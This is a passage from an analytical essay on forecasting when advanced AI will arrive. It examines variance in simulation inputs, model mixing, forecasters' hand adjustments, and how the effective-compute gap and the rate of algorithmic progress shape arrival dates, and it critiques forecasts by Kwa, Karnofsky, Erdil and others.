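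Tadepalli used this method to find that the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. His *Y* is 1 in simulations that produce an explosion and 0 in the rest, so its variance is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction that produce one. The variance is 0.25 over all the simulations. It is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, where none produces an explosion, and 0.13 among the fifth with the fastest, where most do.

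The other five inputs together account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions among the inputs, and it disappears only when the forecaster knows all six. A forecaster who learned that efficiency grows 2.3x a year, for example, would still need to know whether research effort grows faster.

These shares depend on the ranges a forecaster chooses. An input fixed at a single value, like the algorithmic rate in Kwa's model, gets a share of zero no matter how important it is.

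The shares of variance also stop adding up to 100% when inputs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.6 in the worked example, learning the algorithmic rate would remove 85% of the variance in total growth, and learning the compute rate would remove 74%, because each is evidence about the other. A forecaster who expects that correlation can therefore improve their forecast of algorithmic progress by watching how fast companies buy chips.

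### Mixing models

All the simulations so far assume that both rates stay constant after the start of 2027. If the forecaster gives 80% weight to the simulation with a correlation of 0.6 and 20% to a second model, in which a chip shortage halves the growth of effective compute from the start, the 90th percentile moves from July 2036 to December 2039.

Nearly three-quarters of the simulations that arrive after that date come from the slow model, so the late end of the forecast depends mostly on that model's weight. Cutting the weight to 10% would bring the 90th percentile forward to mid-2038. Forecasters choose such weights by judgement, as the AI Futures team did when it weighted its three ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder.

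Mixing models is different from averaging their inputs. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, about 3.2x, 2.7x, 2.5x and 1.1x a year, by averaging both the estimates and the widths of their uncertainty ranges, with half the weight on the first. The result is a single curve centred on 2.5x a year, and its width doesn't reflect how far apart the four estimates are.

A mixture would instead pick one of the four sources for each simulation and draw a rate from that source's range. By a rough calculation, this would barely change the chance that efficiency returns exceed 1, from 56% to about 57%. But a sixth of the simulations would have returns near 0.1, and the chance of returns above 2.5 would more than double, from under 3% to about 6%. The averaged curve therefore gives about the right odds of returns above 1 but understates the chance of very low or very high returns.

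### Adjusting the result by hand

No set of simulations covers mistakes in the models themselves, so some forecasters change the output by judgement. Lifland's move from late 2030 to mid-2032 for the automated coder was an adjustment of this kind, and he also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In AI Futures Project's account, he gave two main reasons:

- **Unknown mistakes.** The team's earlier model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland had distrusted it and said 2030, which he later thought was closer to the truth. He made a smaller allowance this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.
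- **Training data.** The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would delay arrival a little, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data.

His changes lengthened the median wait by about a third and the 90th percentile wait by about 60%. Applying the same proportions to the simulation with a correlation of 0.6 would move its median from October 2032 to late 2034 and its 90th percentile from 2036 to 2042. That is a bigger change to the 90th percentile than the correlation, the shape of the distribution or the second model produced.

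Kokotajlo kept his median and widened both ends of his forecast. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic progress by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. For takeoff, he added his judgement to the simulation as rules. Each run drew a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. A quarter of the runs also had a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. Other people can rerun or dispute rules like these more easily than an intuition.

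After these adjustments, three forecasters using the same model disagreed much more about how late the automated coder might arrive than about how early. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, their 10th percentiles were all between January and June 2027. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

Three months later, new evidence suggested that the model was wrong in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and Halstead had allowed for unknown mistakes by moving towards later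 dates, but the first large mistake they found pointed towards earlier ones. Unknown mistakes justify a wider range, but one past case is weak evidence for which way to shift it.

The team then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers became February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later, because this meant the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

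This filtering uses new evidence without requiring anyone to choose new inputs, but the evidence is itself uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Filtering also can only choose among futures the model already contains. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at nearly everything as one more milestone of AI research. METR's evidence covers only AI research, so it can't show whether a lack of data from other fields would hold up that step.

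### When methods agree

Kokotajlo wrote that the AI Futures Project's three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive had agreed "independently", because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The team acknowledged that it might still have chosen the inputs with a subconscious bias towards its existing views.

How much agreement is worth depends on how far the methods' errors are correlated. If *n* methods each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

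σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) / *n*)

Suppose each of three methods is typically wrong by two years. If their errors are independent, the average of the three is typically wrong by 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 1.9 years, so the second and third methods barely reduce the error. The three methods for forecasting the automated coder share forecasters and a projection of effective compute, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Kwa's separately built model is a better check, although it also needs an estimate of algorithmic progress.

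Sarma and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. They think the evidence for earlier dates is stronger because expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they treat as independent, have all moved in that direction. These methods differ from each other more than the three AI Futures methods do, but the people behind them watch the same benchmarks and read each other's forecasts.

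Their record suggests that they also share errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The groups were right to move their dates earlier, but those dates were still too late, even though most of the groups agreed.

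## Which conclusions about AI's arrival hold across the plausible range?

As of the end of 2026, AI's forecast arrival date depends more on how much additional effective compute AI needs than on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the number of years until AI arrives if it needs 2, 4 or 6 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, calculated by dividing each gap by the total OOMs gained per year. The first three rows assume that physical compute keeps growing 2.6x a year, as in Kwa's model. The other rows assume that this growth immediately drops to 1.25x a year, and that either algorithms keep improving at their old rate or half of their progress slows in proportion to the drop.

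| Physical compute | Gap | 2x | 3x | 6x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.6x a year | 2 OOMs | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Grows 2.6x a year | 4 OOMs | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Grows 2.6x a year | 6 OOMs | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Drops to 1.25x, algorithms unaffected | 2 OOMs | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Drops to 1.25x, algorithms unaffected | 4 OOMs | 10.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Drops to 1.25x, algorithms unaffected | 6 OOMs | 15.1 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
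| Drops to 1.25x, algorithms slow too | 2 OOMs | 7.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Drops to 1.25x, algorithms slow too | 4 OOMs | 14.2 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Drops to 1.25x, algorithms slow too | 6 OOMs | 21.2 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 |

If compute keeps growing 2.6x a year, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 2x to 10x a year brings arrival forward by 1.4 years when the gap in effective compute is 2 OOMs and by 4.1 years when it is 6. Widening the gap from 2 to 6 OOMs delays arrival by 4.5 years if algorithmic progress is 3x a year and by 2.8 years if it is 10x.

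Forecasters have argued for gaps of all these sizes. Crox put full automation 5.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond the best systems of 2024. Two more years of growth at 12x a year would reduce that gap to about 3 OOMs. The middle values in Kwa's model leave about 5 OOMs before AI can do 99% of AI research. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts imply a gap of less than 2 OOMs.

The table leaves out AI's help with research. If AI takes over 20%, then 40%, 60% and finally 80% of research tasks as a gap of 4 OOMs closes, the waits fall to 3.7, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.6 years, from the slowest rate of algorithmic progress to the fastest. The difference between the longest and shortest waits shrinks from 2.8 years to 2.1.

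The next table sorts some common claims about arrival by the rates at which they are true.

| Claim | Conditions | True at | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2036 | Gap of 6 OOMs or less, compute grows 2.6x | Every rate | Whether the conditions hold |
| Before 2033 | Gap of 6 OOMs, compute grows 2.6x | 6x and 10x | The rate |
| Before 2030 | Gap of 4 OOMs, compute grows 2.6x | 10x only | The rate, and AI's help with research |
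| Before 2036 | Gap of 4 OOMs, compute and algorithms both slow now | 6x and 10x | The rate |
| During 2027 | Gap of 2 OOMs, compute grows 2.6x | No rate | The gap, and how much progress is speeding up |
| After 2040 | Gap of 6 OOMs or less, compute grows 2.6x | No rate | Whether compute stalls, or whether effective compute is enough |

### Arrival in 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simple extrapolations, most of which ignore further speed-up from automation, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

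Effective compute would have to grow 100-fold to close a gap of two orders of magnitude within a year. If physical compute grows 2.6x in that year, algorithms would have to improve about 38x, far above the highest reference rate.

But the reference rates were mostly measured before Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. Algorithms are only one of two sources of growth in effective compute, so if software accounts for all of the doubling, as Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), algorithmic progress must have sped up more than twofold, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. A rate that used to be 3x a year would then be between 16x and 27x.

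If the doubled pace continues, every wait in the first three rows of the first table halves. Closing a gap of 2 OOMs would then take about 13 months for a forecaster who estimated the earlier rate at 3x, and 10 months for one who estimated it at 6x. Arrival in 2027 therefore requires a gap of 2 OOMs or less, or further acceleration.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well supported the doubling is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At a speed-up of 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, a forecaster who started from 3x a year would expect closing 2 OOMs to take 21 months.

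The cause of the speed-up also matters. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more chips for experiments as they become more productive. Accounting for that extra compute lowers AI's share to less than half. If he is right, part of the new pace depends on Anthropic's supply of chips, and forecasters should not assume all of it would continue if compute grew slowly.

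The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems about right, because the date depends on whether a speed-up that outsiders have observed for only about a year will continue, and a small error in estimating the acceleration changes the forecast.

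### Kwa's claim about 2036

In his research note for METR, Kwa wrote that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. If compute grows 2.6x a year, nine years of growth would close an effective compute gap of 6.4 OOMs with algorithmic progress of 2x a year, 8.0 with 3x, 10.7 with 6x and 12.7 with 10x. The claim therefore holds at all of these rates if the gap is no more than about 6 OOMs.

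This conclusion is less safe at the edge of Kwa's assumptions. If automation rises as slowly as he allows, going from 37.5% to 99% takes 9.3 OOMs. Counting from the model's start in January 2026 and leaving out AI's help with research, that would take until late 2033 if algorithms improve 6x a year, mid-2036 at 3x and the end of 2038 at 2x. Kwa fixed this rate at 5x, so his simulations never combine slow automation with slow algorithmic progress.

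The claim also depends heavily on its exceptions. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, no breakthroughs in the design of AI systems, and companies finding no useful new ways to spend resources. His model already includes part of this, with compute growth slowing after 2029 and staff growth falling from 100% a year to 10%. With his compute schedule, a gap of 6 OOMs and algorithms improving 2x a year, arrival is delayed to the second half of 2036.

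If compute suddenly stalls and algorithms slow as a result, five of the table's twelve combinations of gap and rate miss 2036. Kwa could reasonably call that a wall, and his claim would still hold, but readers would need to know how likely a wall is. He named four things that companies have scaled up so far, including pre-training and the computation a model uses when answering, and thought one or two more could keep progress going. That is a reason to think a wall is less likely, but it doesn't give a probability.

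One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model objected that Kwa's model was implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than his model implied and said he had no well-considered probabilities. The model is overconfident because Kwa drew its inputs independently and from triangular distributions.

Kwa's main evidence against very late dates doesn't depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier. On the curve Kwa uses, the logarithm of the odds, ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)), rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. It rose by at least 0.88 over that year, from at most −1.39 to −0.51. At the same pace, reaching 99% automation, or 4.60, would take at most another 5.8 years, until late 2031.

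This calculation is very sensitive to measurements that nobody has made well. If AI could already do 30% of tasks at the start of 2025, the yearly rise was only 0.34, and 99% automation would arrive in 2041. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now estimate a 12-fold uplift from the company's internal models. In Kwa's model, that corresponds to about 92% automation, and a straight line from the start of 2026 would reach 99% around the middle of 2027. Staff probably overestimate their own gains, and the fast trend at Anthropic makes 2041 look unlikely. Even so, plausible readings of the uplift data give a wider range of dates than the reference rates do for any gap in the first three rows of the table.

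### Bounds and single dates

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argued that Cotra's biological anchors model can be useful without giving the most likely date. He conceded that her method assumes transformative AI will be produced by brute-force trial and error on long tasks, and that compute is the only serious obstacle. He thought the first assumption was almost certainly wrong and the second probably wrong. But he concluded from her work that compute would eventually become so plentiful that it would be surprising if transformative AI had still not arrived.

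He gave his own probabilities and the range he would find defensible in someone else.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The 10% lower bound on the probability that AI arrives by 2036 has held up well, but the 50% upper bound has not, because every wait in the first three rows of the grid ends before 2036. Anyone who thinks that effective compute is sufficient, that the gap is at most 6 orders of magnitude and that compute will keep growing should now put the probability well above 50%.

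His bounds failed on that side partly because the date when compute becomes plentiful also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. He based his view of 2060 on training runs like those of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, which become affordable in 2063 in the simplified version of her model with her inputs. If algorithms keep improving without a ceiling, that date moves to 2042 at 2x a year, 2037 at 3x, 2032 at 6x and 2030 at 10x. An error in the rate therefore shifts a bound as well as a central estimate, and this bound would have been about 20 years too late even at 2x, the slowest reference rate.

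The bounding argument is also better at limiting how late AI could arrive than how early. If compute is plentiful by some year, a shortage of compute can't explain a later arrival. But scarce compute can't rule out an earlier one, since a better method, such as the neuroscience-inspired breakthrough Karnofsky mentioned as a possibility, can lower the requirement. As of 2026, if enough effective compute is sufficient for AI, the remaining gap is at most 6 orders of magnitude, and compute does not stall, AI arrives by about mid-2035 at every reference rate.

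Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends wide uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Its author's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range, and that most of them have wide distributions. For example, in a chart he reproduces, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top experts runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

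Uncertainty about the algorithmic rate can't produce a 100-year tail. The longest wait in the grid is 21 years, and it combines the widest gap, the slowest rate and an immediate stall. A longer tail has to come from other causes, such as a war, a ban, or an ability that no amount of training with present methods would produce. These possibilities deserve some weight. But disagreement among forecasters is a weaker reason for a long tail when their track records differ, and Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most.

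### The case for much later dates

The best survey evidence for late arrival comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do agree, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' date for a 50% chance is closer to 2057.

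The lateness comes partly from a demanding milestone. The AI has to be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Such an AI could arrive years after one that takes over a company's own research.

The panel's short-term forecasts are a reason to trust its long-term ones less. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The same experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is only 1.4 doublings above METR's measurement, which would take about ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, so they seem to have expected the trend almost to stop.

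Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who now works at Google DeepMind, has made the most detailed argument for late dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within 10 years. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is not central to any of his three main arguments.

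Remote workers earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and Erdil assumed that AI would have automated their work once its revenue reached that level. Extrapolating the chip company NVIDIA's revenue growth gave a date seven to eight years away. He expected growth to slow by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, and wrote that the exact figure didn't matter because any slowdown would put the date decades away.

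The date depends a good deal on how much growth slows with each doubling of revenue. NVIDIA's sales of AI chips were about $100 billion in 2024, so revenue has to double 7.6 times. If the first doubling takes a year, the total is about 33 years when growth slows by 30% per doubling, 18 years at 20% and 11 years at 10%. A 10% slowdown therefore gives a date in the 2030s.

Erdil also argued that AI's advantage in speed and cost should shrink as it takes over work that evolution has optimised human brains to do. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, by his estimate, less than ten times faster at research tasks like those OpenAI's Deep Research performs. He therefore expected that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do that work. He assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per brain. At the end of 2024,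 all of NVIDIA's datacentre chips together supplied about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP a second, roughly 1/2,000 of the total for all human brains at that rate.

How quickly that gap of 3.3 OOMs closes does depend on algorithmic progress, but in running AI rather than training it. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6x a year and AI started out as efficient as a brain, chips alone would close the gap in eight years. If the computation needed to run AI on a given task also fell 3x a year, closing it would take under four years. Erdil's estimate is longer because his path to 10²⁶ FLOP a second in 20 years has the world's chips growing only about 1.7x a year and doesn't count better software. He said it was unclear whether AI would be more or less efficient than a brain.

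The third argument is that AI can't speed up its own research much without more chips and real-world data. Here Erdil came closest to questioning the rate of algorithmic progress. He thought most important innovations take experimental compute to discover and work only at large scale, so he saw no reason for software progress to continue at its current pace if compute stopped growing. The last three rows of the grid cover this case. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and said a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed.

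Erdil's current median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast in which he and Kokotajlo compared forecasts. If compute keeps growing 2.6x a year, arrival in mid-2040 implies a remaining gap of about 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute if algorithms improve 2x a year, 12 at 3x, 16 at 6x and 19 at 10x. The gap between GPT-3 and the requirement Cotra estimated in 2020 was also 12 OOMs. If compute stalls now and slows algorithms with it, the same date implies a gap of only about 4 OOMs at 2x and 5 at 3x. So a forecaster can reach 2040 by expecting a stall or, like Erdil, by doubting that training AI with more effective compute will be enough to make it do most jobs.

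In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Erdil's median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, while Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was 4. Erdil's median has since moved from about 2063 to 2045 and then to 2040, on slightly different definitions. He also gives a 10% to 20% chance that a software-only explosion happens within three years, and describes this as his main disagreement with Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%. Both could accept the same measured rate of algorithmic progress and still disagree, because the dispute is over whether AI researchers can keep improving software with fixed chips and little new data.

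*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises doubts about how far AI has already come. It compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly 2 OOMs of effective compute if algorithms improve 3x a year. If the mismatch stays constant, Naam's finding moves a forecaster from one gap in the grid to the next, which delays arrival by 2.2 years at that rate. But he also reports that the mismatch is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, benchmark trends will keep understating the gap, and a more accurate estimate of the algorithmic rate won't correct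 the error.
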